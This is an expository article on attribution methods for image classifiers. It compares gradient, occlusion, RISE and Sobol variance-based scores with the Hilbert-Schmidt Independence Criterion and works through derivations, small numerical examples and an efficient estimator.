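# The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion as a feature attribution score, and how it differs from variance-based importance

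## How gradient, masking and variance-based scores are made

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is a statistical measure of dependence. With suitable kernels, the functions it uses to compare values, it equals zero exactly when two random quantities are independent. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (Da Veiga, 2013) proposed using it to find which inputs of a computer simulation matter. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) applied it to neural networks. The method hides random parts of an image, records the network's output each time, and scores each part by how strongly the output depends on whether that part was visible.

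Some earlier attribution scores use the gradient of the model's output with respect to the image. Others use the change in the output when part of the image is hidden, or the variance of the output over many random changes to the image. HSIC keeps the random masking but computes a different statistic from the results.

Gradient, masking and variance-based methods are all attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to one output of a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) writes an attribution method as a function Φ(f, x) that takes a model f and an input x and returns one real number for each input variable. A higher number means a more important variable, but the definition doesn't bound the numbers or specify what "important" means. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

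In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined why ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. Their heat map for the class "cow" was hottest over the one black sheep. They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep, but the heat map could not confirm this, because it shows only where the evidence lies in the picture, not why that region raised the score for "cow".

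Scoring single pixels by trial and error takes a lot of computation, so many methods divide the image into a coarse grid of d patches and score those instead.

### The slope of the output

The oldest approach for deep image classifiers needs only calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is f(x) = wᵀx + b. There the size of the weight w_i measures how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. The gradient score of pixel i is therefore

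score_i = | ∂f(x) / ∂x_i |

and for a colour image Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the pixel's three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, yields the scores of all pixels at once.

Gradient methods are fast, but the user needs access to the inside of the network, which a company that sells predictions over the internet rarely provides. The derivative also describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, not larger ones such as deleting an ear. Novello and colleagues add that gradients often vanish when the score under study is close to its maximum. This happens with the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a confident network can have tiny gradients over the object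 it recognises. Simonyan and colleagues avoid this flattening by using the raw class score, before the softmax, but its gradient still describes only very small changes.

Pixel-level gradient maps also tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Grad-CAM, a popular remedy, instead uses gradients at a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, sums the maps using those weights, and keeps the positive part. The result is smoother but has only that layer's resolution, and the method still needs access to the network's internals.

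### Hiding parts of the image

Masking methods instead treat the network as a black box, hiding part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across test images and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The part of an image that a strongly active feature responds to can differ from the part that most affects the output. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

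This procedure goes by the name of Occlusion. In Fel's notation, the score of a patch is the drop in the output when that patch alone disappears:

score_i = f(x) − f(x with patch i at the baseline)

The baseline is the value that replaces a hidden patch, for example black or grey. A mask is the list of what to hide: a vector M = (M_1, ..., M_d) of bits, with M_i = 1 if patch i stays and M_i = 0 if the baseline replaces it. If u(M) is the mask stretched to the size of the image and μ is the baseline, the network receives

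x ⊙ u(M) + (1 − u(M)) μ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The output Y for this masked image is then a function of the d bits, with the photograph and the network both fixed. Occlusion uses d masks with a single zero in each.

Every masking score measures the effect of replacing a patch with a baseline, and part of that effect may come from the baseline itself, because no baseline is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may report a balloon when shown an oval region on a plain canvas. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, which reduces this problem, but blurring a small region may remove too little, since a good classifier can often fill in the detail from the surroundings.

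Occlusion's second weakness is that it hides only one patch at a time. Suppose a network recognises a face whenever at least one eye is visible, so that Y = 1 if patch 1 or patch 2 (the eyes) is visible and Y = 0 if both are hidden. Hiding just one eye in the full image doesn't change Y, so Occlusion gives both eyes a score of zero, although Y depends only on them. The effect of hiding both patches is not the sum of their separate effects, which statisticians call an interaction.

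RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many patches at once and at random. Its score for a pixel is the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

score_i = E[Y | M_i = 1]

To estimate it, one draws many masks, runs the network on each masked image, sums the masks weighted by the outputs, and divides by the number of masks and by the probability that a pixel stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a small grid of bits, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Drawing a separate bit for each pixel would give far too many possible masks to sample well, and isolated pixel changes can disturb a classifier in unnatural ways. The enlarged masks take values between 0 and 1, so the formula is a plain average over visible pixels only if one ignores the enlargement, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states.

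In the example of the eyes, assume that each mask bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. RISE then gives each eye a score of 1, since the output is always 1 when that eye is visible. A third patch, which does not affect the output, gets 3/4, the average output over all masks. RISE therefore ranks the patches correctly, whereas Occlusion scores them all zero. However, RISE gives an irrelevant patch the mean output as its score, and this mean varies between images, so a patch's score is informative only relative to the mean for that image.

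### Shares of the variance

Attribution with random masks has the same form as an older problem, global sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find which uncertain inputs affect the result of a large simulation most, such as one of a reservoir or an engine. They treat the inputs X_1, ..., X_d as random variables, run the simulation for many draws, and study how the output Y responds over the whole range of inputs, whereas a gradient measures the response at a single point. Novello and colleagues describe image masking in these terms, with the mask bits as the random inputs.

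The standard answer uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) derives them from the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the average output as X_i changes, with the other inputs averaged out. The remaining term is the variance left over, on average, once X_i is known. The first-order Sobol index is the share that belongs to the changing average:

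S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

The total index reverses the conditioning. Write X_~i for all the inputs except X_i, and subtract from 1 the share of variance that those inputs explain without X_i:

S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the total index as the fraction of the output variance that would remain if every input except X_i were fixed. The total index includes the effects X_i has only in combination with other inputs, which the first-order index leaves out.

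In the simplest case, Y = M_1 + M_2, where M_1 and M_2 are fair bits. Each bit has variance 1/4, so Var(Y) = 1/2. Given M_1, the average output is M_1 + 1/2, which has variance 1/4, so the first-order index is S_1 = (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. Given M_2, the average output is M_2 + 1/2, which also has variance 1/4, so the total index is S_T1 = 1 − (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2. By symmetry, patch 2 has the same indices. The first-order and total indices agree because the bits add without interacting.

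The indices S_1 and S_T1 differ for the two eyes. The output is 1 with probability 3/4, so its variance is 3/16. The average output is 1 if the first eye is visible and 1/2 if it is hidden. The variance of this average is 1/16, and dividing by 3/16 gives S_1 = 1/3. For S_T1, the output has variance 0 when the second eye is visible, because the first then makes no difference, and 1/4 when the second is hidden, because the first then determines the output. These variances average to 1/8, and dividing by 3/16 gives S_T1 = 2/3. The difference of 1/3 between the two indices is the eyes' joint contribution. A third patch that doesn't affect the output scores zero on both.

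The two total indices in this example sum to 4/3. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) states that total indices sum to 1 only if the model is purely additive, and to more than 1 otherwise. The sum exceeds 1 because each interaction is counted once for every input involved. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) therefore argues that neither kind of index properly divides the importance among the inputs. This objection is weaker for a heat map, where the order of the patches matters more than their sum.

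Dividing the variance into separate contributions also requires independent inputs, a condition that *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) states at the start of its account of Sobol indices. Real-world data often violate this condition. Masks can satisfy it because the experimenter can draw the mask bits independently, no matter how similar the underlying pixels are.

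### Sobol indices as a heat map

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, built an image attribution method on the total index. In their main image experiments, they divide the picture into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives d = 121 patches. Each mask assigns every patch a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the patch fades towards a black baseline. They argue that this explores the network's behaviour more finely than switching patches on and off. The mask values come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, a deterministic list of points that covers the space of masks more evenly than random draws do. Y is the network's output for the class being explained, and the score of patch i is an estimate of S_Ti.

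The estimate, due to Jansen, works by swapping. Fel and colleagues draw two tables of masks, A and B, with N masks in each. For patch i they copy A and replace only the column for that patch with the column from B, and they call the copy C(i). Row j of A and row j of C(i) then agree everywhere except in patch i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals its variance, so

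(1 / 2N) Σ_j ( f(A_j) − f(C(i)_j) )²

estimates E[Var(Y | M_~i)], where f(A_j) is short for the output on the image under mask A_j. Division by the estimated variance of Y gives the total index. Every patch needs its own table C(i), so the number of network runs grows with the number of patches.

Fel and colleagues also compute the first-order indices and compare the two maps. In a picture of cats, the eyes matter on their own, but the tufts on the ear tips matter only when an eye is present. A single masking score per patch could not distinguish these cases.

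A variance is never negative, so the index doesn't show whether a patch supports the class or counts against it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant, which multiplies S_Ti by the sign of the patch's Occlusion score. The index also depends on how much the masks hide, because it describes the model's behaviour on masked inputs, which may differ greatly from the original. When Fel and colleagues applied the method to film reviews, masking words instead of patches, the masks deleted about half of the words, often including those that supported the model's decision. Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, identified the important words better, but the difference disappeared when the masks deleted far fewer words.

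Da Veiga criticises variance as "a restricted summary of the output distribution". He starts from a general score that compares the distribution of Y with its distribution when X_i is known, and averages the difference over X_i. If the difference is measured as the squared difference between the two means, the score equals the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. That numerator therefore misses any effect of X_i that doesn't change the mean of Y given X_i.

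A network might output Y = 0 whenever patch 1 is hidden, and +1 or −1, depending on patch 2, whenever patch 1 is visible. If each patch is independently hidden half the time, the mean output is zero whether or not patch 1 is visible, so S_1 = 0, even though showing the patch changes the output from a constant 0 to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total index of patch 1 is 1/2, because it includes the interaction with patch 2. But it is also 1/2 for Y = M_1 + M_2, where showing the patch simply raises the output by one, so the total index doesn't distinguish these two kinds of dependence. This raises the question of what a score adds by comparing whole distributions of the output, not just their means or variances.

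## What HSIC measures

HSIC extends covariance, the most familiar measure of dependence between two numbers X and Y:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]

Independent variables have zero covariance, but so do some dependent ones. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and let Y = X². Then E[X] = 0 and E[XY] = E[X³] = 0, so the covariance is zero even though X determines Y. Covariance measures only the linear trend. Here Y falls by one as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises by one as X goes from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

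Squaring X first reveals the dependence, because Cov(X², Y) = Var(Y) = 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. More generally, X and Y are independent exactly when Cov(f(X), g(Y)) = 0 for every pair of bounded functions f and g. Checking every pair one at a time is impossible, so HSIC combines the covariances for a whole space of functions into one number, which kernels make computable.

### Kernels and their function spaces

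A kernel k(x, x') gives the similarity of two values. It has to be symmetric, so that k(x, x') = k(x', x), and positive definite, which means that

Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

for any values x_1, ..., x_m and any real weights a_1, ..., a_m. These conditions guarantee that the kernel is an inner product in disguise. There is a feature map φ that turns each value x into a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, such that k(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩.

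The feature of the linear kernel, k(x, x') = xx', is x itself. The equality kernel is 1 if x = x' and 0 otherwise. On the values −1, 0 and 1, its features are the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2σ²), falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the values move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Its features have infinitely many dimensions, but the formula gives their inner products without computing the features themselves. Novello and colleagues use a version of the equality kernel for mask bits and a Gaussian kernel for network outputs.

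A feature vector can also be a function. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, use the standard choice φ(x) = k(x, ·), the function that gives the similarity of x to every other value. These functions generate the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k, and by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem every kernel has exactly one such space. For every function f in it,

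f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩

The reproducing property is that f(x) equals the inner product of f with the feature of x. With the equality kernel on the values −1, 0 and 1, a function is a list of three numbers, (f(−1), f(0), f(1)), and its inner product with (1, 0, 0), the feature of −1, is f(−1). The RKHS of this kernel contains every function on the three values. The RKHS of the linear kernel contains only straight lines through the origin, f(x) = ax, which cannot detect the parabola.

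### Distributions as points

The mean embedding of X is the average of its feature vectors, μ_X = E[φ(X)]. By the reproducing property, E[f(X)] = ⟨f, μ_X⟩ for every f in the RKHS, so μ_X determines the average of every such function. Under the equality kernel, μ_X is the list of probabilities, here (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Under the linear kernel, μ_X is just the mean E[X] and contains no other information about the distribution.

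A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because many distributions share a mean. Among the kernels that are characteristic for real vectors, Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2017), in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels*, list the Gaussian, the Laplacian and the Matérn family. They also state a test for bounded kernels. On a finite set of values, the test requires that

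Σ_x Σ_x' k(x, x') F(x) F(x') > 0

for all weights F(x) that sum to zero and are not all zero. Such weights are, up to scale, the difference between two distributions, and the double sum is the squared length of that difference in the RKHS. For the equality kernel the sum reduces to Σ_x F(x)², which is positive, so the equality kernel is characteristic on any finite set, including the two values of a mask bit.

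The distance between two mean embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If Z and Z' are independent draws from a distribution P, and W and W' are independent draws from Q, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(Z, Z')] + E[k(W, W')] − 2 E[k(Z, W)]

This adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference E[f(Z)] − E[f(W)] that any function f of norm at most 1 in the RKHS can produce. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) also gives this definition.

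The network from the earlier example always outputs 0 when patch 1 is hidden, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is visible. Both output distributions have mean zero, so their MMD with the linear kernel is zero. With the equality kernel, two draws with the patch hidden always match, two draws with it visible match half the time, and a draw with it hidden never matches a draw with it visible. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 1/2 − 0 = 3/2.

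### The cross-covariance operator

Dependence is a property of pairs, so Y needs its own kernel l, with feature map ψ and mean embedding μ_Y. X and Y can then be different kinds of object, such as a bit and a real number. Replacing the numbers in the definition of covariance with their features gives the cross-covariance operator:

C_XY = E[(φ(X) − μ_X) ⊗ (ψ(Y) − μ_Y)]

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. For two ordinary vectors it is the table of all products of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. The table acts as an operator because it turns a function g of Y into a function of X, and for all f and g in the two spaces

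⟨f, C_XY g⟩ = Cov(f(X), g(Y))

One object thus holds the covariances of all pairs of functions. With equality kernels on finitely many values, its entries are P(X = x, Y = y) − P(X = x) P(Y = y), the actual probability of each pair minus the probability it would have under independence. For Y = X² they are:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | −1/9 | 1/9 |
| X = 0 | 2/9 | −2/9 |
| X = 1 | −1/9 | 1/9 |

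For example, X = 0 and Y = 0 occur together with probability 1/3. If X and Y were independent, that probability would be 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9, which is 2/9 lower.

HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of this operator, which measures its overall size:

HSIC(X, Y) = ‖C_XY‖²_HS = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(u_i(X), v_j(Y))²

Here u_1, u_2, ... and v_1, v_2, ... are orthonormal bases of the RKHSs of k and l, respectively. The functions in each basis have norm 1 and inner product 0 with one another, and every function in the space can be built from them. For a finite table, the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The table above has four entries of size 1/9 and two of size 2/9, so HSIC = 4/81 + 8/81 = 4/27.

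The sum is the same for every orthonormal basis. In the example, one such basis for functions of X consists of a constant, the line x/√2 and the curve (3x² − 2)/√6, and one for functions of Y consists of a constant and (2y − 1)/√2. The constants have zero covariance with everything, and the line in x has zero covariance with Y, so only the curve contributes. Its covariance with (2Y − 1)/√2 is 2√3/9, whose square is again 4/27. All of the HSIC therefore comes from the curved relationship that ordinary covariance misses. With linear kernels for both variables, the only basis functions are x and y, up to sign, so HSIC is Cov(X, Y)², which is zero here.

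Since every term is a square, HSIC is never negative and does not indicate the direction of an effect. In the example, Y = −X² has the same HSIC as Y = X².

If there are infinitely many basis functions, the sum must also be finite. Bounded kernels such as the Gaussian guarantee this, as *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024) notes. Sejdinovic and colleagues give a weaker condition, that E[k(X, X)] and E[l(Y, Y)] are finite. The unbounded linear kernel meets this condition whenever X and Y have finite variance.

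### The formula in terms of kernels

To compute HSIC, one needs neither the operator nor a basis. Multiplying out the definition gives

C_XY = E[φ(X) ⊗ ψ(Y)] − μ_X ⊗ μ_Y

which has the same form as E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]. Call the two parts a and b. The squared norm of their difference is ⟨a, a⟩ + ⟨b, b⟩ − 2⟨a, b⟩. The inner product of two tensor products is the product of the separate inner products, so

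⟨φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y), φ(x') ⊗ ψ(y')⟩ = k(x, x') l(y, y')

Now let (X', Y') be an independent copy of the pair (X, Y), a second draw from the same joint distribution. The three inner products become

⟨a, a⟩ = E[k(X, X') l(Y, Y')]

⟨b, b⟩ = E[k(X, X')] E[l(Y, Y')]

⟨a, b⟩ = E[ E[k(X, X') | X] · E[l(Y, Y') | Y] ]

In the last line, the inner averages give the typical similarity of one fixed X to a random X', and of the Y that came with it to a random Y'. Putting the parts together,

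HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X') l(Y, Y')] + E[k(X, X')] E[l(Y, Y')] − 2 E[ E[k(X, X') | X] · E[l(Y, Y') | Y] ]

The feature maps have disappeared, leaving only averages of kernel values, which one can estimate from a sample of pairs.

For Y = X² with equality kernels, each term is a probability of a match. In the first term, two draws match in both X and Y whenever they match in X, which has probability 1/3. For the second term, two independent Y values match with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, so the product is 1/3 · 5/9 = 5/27. For the third, every value of X matches a random draw with probability 1/3, and the average match probability for Y is again 5/9, which gives 5/27 before doubling. The result agrees with the sum over the table:

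HSIC = 1/3 + 5/27 − 10/27 = 4/27

With linear kernels, the three terms are E[XY]², E[X]² E[Y]² and 2 E[XY] E[X] E[Y]. All of them are zero.

A more compact version uses centred kernels. The centred version of k is the inner product of the features after subtracting their mean:

k_c(x, x') = k(x, x') − E[k(x, X)] − E[k(x', X)] + E[k(X, X')]

The centred kernel l_c is defined in the same way for Y. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) defines HSIC directly as

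HSIC(X, Y) = E[k_c(X, X') l_c(Y, Y')]

HSIC is large when two draws that are unusually similar in X also tend to be unusually similar in Y. If X and Y are independent, the expectation splits into E[k_c(X, X')] · E[l_c(Y, Y')], and both factors are zero because the kernels are centred. Adding a constant to a kernel leaves HSIC unchanged, because centring removes the constant.

### The distance from independence

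The two parts of the cross-covariance operator are themselves mean embeddings. The product k(x, x') l(y, y') is a kernel on pairs, with feature map φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y). Under this kernel, E[φ(X) ⊗ ψ(Y)] is the mean embedding of the joint distribution P_XY, and μ_X ⊗ μ_Y is the mean embedding of the product of the marginals, P_X P_Y. HSIC is the squared distance between them:

HSIC(X, Y) = MMD²(P_XY, P_X P_Y)

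The product of the marginals has the same X and Y values as the joint distribution, in the same proportions, but pairs them at random. In an attribution experiment, one could approximate it by shuffling the outputs while keeping the masks in order. If shuffling doesn't change the distribution of pairs, the mask bit carries no information about the output. In the parabola example, the joint distribution puts probability 1/3 on each of the pairs (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), while random pairing spreads the probability over all six cells of the table. Each entry in the table is the difference between the two probabilities for that pair.

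Some texts, such as Szabó and Sriperumbudur's, use the name HSIC for the norm itself, while Novello et al. and Larsen and Alexanderian use it for the squared norm. Squaring the norm changes the scores but not the order in which HSIC ranks the inputs.

### When zero means independence

If X and Y are independent, HSIC is zero for any kernels, because the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals and the distance between them is zero. The converse needs a condition on the kernels:

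If k and l are both characteristic, then HSIC(X, Y) = 0 if and only if X and Y are independent.

Earlier results required stronger conditions, such as a product kernel that is characteristic on the space of pairs. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, showed that each kernel only has to be characteristic for its own variable. This is easier to satisfy when the variables differ in kind, such as an orthogonal matrix and a vector of non-negative numbers. His proof covers kernels that depend only on the difference between two values and approach zero as that difference grows. Szabó and Sriperumbudur give the general statement, which follows from combining two earlier results.

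The argument deals with one variable at a time, and it is short when X and Y take finitely many values. Let θ(x, y) = P(X = x, Y = y) − P(X = x) P(Y = y), and suppose that HSIC is zero, so that C_XY = 0. For any function f in the RKHS of k, this implies

Σ_y [ Σ_x θ(x, y) f(x) ] ψ(y) = 0

The weights in square brackets sum to zero over y, because every row of θ sums to zero. Since l is characteristic, weights that sum to zero can cancel in this way only if they are all zero, so Σ_x θ(x, y) f(x) = 0 for each y and every f. The columns of θ also sum to zero, so the same reasoning with k gives θ(x, y) = 0 for all x and y. The actual probability of every pair therefore equals its probability under independence.

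Both kernels have to be characteristic for zero HSIC to imply independence. Gretton's counterexample takes points spread evenly around a circle centred at the origin, with X and Y as the coordinates, a characteristic kernel for X and a linear kernel for Y. X determines Y up to its sign, but both signs are equally likely, so the mean of Y given X is always zero. Cov(f(X), Y) is then zero for every function f, and so is HSIC. The parabola Y = X², with X distributed symmetrically about zero, is a counterexample when the kernel for X is linear. Every covariance in the sum then has the form Cov(X, g(X²)), which is zero by symmetry whatever kernel Y has. As a mask score, HSIC with a linear output kernel would register only changes in the mean output, a limitation it would share with the first-order Sobol index.

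With an equality kernel for a mask bit and a Gaussian kernel for the output, both conditions hold. The exact HSIC of a patch is then zero only if the output has the same distribution, over random masks, whether the patch is visible or hidden. Larsen and Alexanderian cite a recent proof that Gaussian kernels are characteristic on every separable Hilbert space, including spaces of curves and time series, so the theorem also covers models that output a curve instead of a single number.

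The theorem concerns two variables, or two groups of variables each treated as one. HSIC can be extended to test whether three or more variables are mutually independent, but Szabó and Sriperumbudur showed that characteristic kernels are then no longer sufficient in general. Universal kernels are sufficient. They satisfy a stronger condition, that functions in their RKHS can approximate any continuous function in a suitable class as closely as desired. The two conditions are equivalent for continuous, bounded kernels on real vectors that depend only on the difference between their two inputs, such as the Gaussian.

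A positive value is harder to interpret than zero. Doubling either kernel doubles HSIC without any change in the dependence, and Larsen and Alexanderian point out that a large raw value has no direct meaning as "influence". A common remedy is to divide by the HSIC of each variable with itself, as one does to turn a covariance into a correlation:

R² = HSIC(X, Y) / √( HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y) )

In the parabola example with equality kernels, HSIC(X, X) = 2/9 and HSIC(Y, Y) = 16/81, so R² = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The index is below 1 even though X determines Y, because the index is symmetric in the two variables and Y does not determine X.

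### Origin and the link to distance covariance

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced HSIC. Statisticians developed a closely related measure, distance covariance, separately. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov published it in 2007. Its square has the same three terms as HSIC, with distances |X − X'| and |Y − Y'| in place of similarities. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the two measures belong to one family. A kernel k generates the distance

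ρ(x, x') = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')

and when one substitutes this expression for both distances, every part that depends on only one of the two draws cancels. What remains is (−2) · (−2) = 4 times the kernel expression, so the squared distance covariance equals 4 · HSIC. The ordinary distance |x − x'| comes from the kernel (|x| + |x'| − |x − x'|)/2, which is characteristic, and for the parabola it gives a squared distance covariance of 8/81. The squared distance (x − x')² comes from the linear kernel, and with it the result is zero again.

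## Estimating HSIC from a sample, and what it costs

The exact HSIC of a patch is an average over every possible mask. A 7 by 7 grid has 2^49 masks, about 563 trillion, and each requires a run of the network. In practice, one runs the network on n random masks and estimates every patch's score from those runs.

### The trace estimator

The kernel formula for HSIC contains only expectations, so the simplest estimate replaces each expectation with an average over the sample. For one patch, let m_1, ..., m_n be its bits in the n masks and y_1, ..., y_n the outputs. Write K_ij = k(m_i, m_j) and L_ij = l(y_i, y_j) for the kernel values of each pair of masks. Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent (2026), in *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators*, give the estimate as

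HSIC_n = (1/n²) Σ_ij K_ij L_ij + (1/n⁴) Σ_ij K_ij · Σ_qr L_qr − (2/n³) Σ_ijr K_ij L_jr

with one sum for each term of the exact formula. A shorter expression for the same number is

HSIC_n = tr(KHLH) / n²

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All three matrices have n rows and n columns. K holds the similarity of each pair of masks at this patch. With the equality kernel, an entry is 1 if both masks show the patch or both hide it, and 0 otherwise. L holds the similarity of each pair of outputs. H has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else, and it centres the data. Multiplying K by H on both sides gives

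(HKH)_ij = K_ij − (mean of row i) − (mean of row j) + (mean of all entries)

which is the sample version of the centred kernel k_c. Since HH = H, centring both matrices has the same effect on the trace as centring only one, so the estimate is also (1/n²) Σ_ij (HKH)_ij L_ij.

Centring removes similarity that would exist even without dependence. If a network gives the same output for every mask, every entry of L is 1, and the uncentred sum Σ_ij K_ij L_ij counts the pairs of masks that have the same value at the patch. This count is large even though the output doesn't depend on the patch. The centred sum is zero because the rows of HKH sum to zero.

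The trace estimate equals the HSIC of the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each observed pair of bit and output, so like any HSIC it is never negative.

Novello and colleagues divide the trace by (n − 1)² instead of n². This multiplies every score by the same factor, (n/(n − 1))², so it doesn't change the ranking of the patches. At n = 1,536, the larger of the two sample sizes in their main tests, the factor is 1.0013.

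### Four masks by hand

Take an image with two patches and a network that gives these outputs:

| Mask | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Showing patch 1 raises the output by 0.7 and showing patch 2 raises it by 0.1. For the outputs, use the Gaussian kernel l(y, y') = exp(−(y − y')² / 0.5), which has bandwidth 0.5. Its matrix L is

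| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.375 | 0.278 |
| Mask 2 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.375 |
| Mask 3 | 0.375 | 0.487 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Mask 4 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.980 | 1 |

For the bits, we can use the equality kernel. Each patch is visible in half of the masks, so every row of K has mean 1/2, and the centred matrix HKH has entries of +1/2 where two masks agree about the patch and −1/2 where they disagree. The trace is then half the sum of the entries of L for pairs that agree, minus half the sum for pairs that disagree.

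For patch 1, masks 1 and 2 agree, and so do masks 3 and 4. The entries of L for agreeing pairs, including each mask paired with itself, sum to 7.921, and the other entries sum to 3.031. The trace is (7.921 − 3.031)/2 = 2.445, and dividing by 16 gives a score of 0.153.

For patch 2, masks 1 and 3 agree, and so do masks 2 and 4. The sums are 5.501 and 5.450, so the trace is 0.0254 and the score is 0.0016. Patch 1 scores 96 times as high as patch 2. Dividing by (n − 1)² = 9 instead gives 0.272 for patch 1 and 0.0028 for patch 2, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

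Two patches can have only these four masks. If each is equally likely, 0.153 and 0.0016 are the exact HSIC values. A random sample usually contains some masks more often than others and may miss some entirely, so its estimate generally differs from the exact value.

Bits also allow a shortcut. Let c_i = m_i − m̄, where m̄ is the fraction of masks that show the patch. With the equality kernel, HKH = 2ccᵀ, and so

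HSIC_n = (2/n²) cᵀLc

For patch 1, c = (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and cᵀLc = 1.222, which again gives 0.153. The matrix L doesn't depend on the patch, so we can compute it once and reuse it for the whole grid.

### From n³ to n² operations

Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. For n = 1,536 that is 3.6 billion per product. Larsen and Alexanderian avoid the products for any pair of kernels. Let z be the vector with every entry equal to 1/√n, so that H = I − zzᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the trace gives four terms, two of which are equal:

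tr(KHLH) = tr(KL) − 2⟨Kz, Lz⟩ + ⟨z, Kz⟩⟨z, Lz⟩

Both matrices are symmetric, so tr(KL) is the sum of K_ij L_ij over all entries. The vectors Kz and Lz contain the row sums of K and L, divided by √n. Computing each piece takes about n² operations, or 2.4 million for n = 1,536.

The identity also removes the need to hold whole matrices in memory. The algorithm of Larsen and Alexanderian goes through the sample one column at a time:

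1. Start with S = 0.
2. For each i from 1 to n, compute column i of K and column i of L, and call them a and b.
3. Add ⟨a, b⟩ to S, and store the two numbers u_i = ⟨a, z⟩ and v_i = ⟨b, z⟩.
4. After the last column, return (S − 2⟨u, v⟩ + ⟨u, z⟩⟨v, z⟩) / n².

For patch 1 in the example, the first columns are a = (1, 1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 0.980, 0.375, 0.278). They add 1.980 to S and give u_1 = 1 and v_1 = 1.317. The other three columns also add 1.980 each, so the final value of S is 7.921. With ⟨u, v⟩ = 5.476, ⟨u, z⟩ = 2 and ⟨v, z⟩ = 2.738, the result is (7.921 − 10.952 + 5.476)/16 = 0.153.

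The computer holds only one column of each matrix at a time, plus the vectors u and v, so storage grows with n instead of n². For image attribution, this saving in memory matters less than the saving in time. A matrix for 1,536 masks takes about 19 megabytes in double precision. The column method begins to be useful at around 13,000 masks, where a matrix takes 1.35 gigabytes. Novello and colleagues compute the scores with vectorised tensor operations and report that this takes negligible time compared with the forward passes, which run the network on the masked images.

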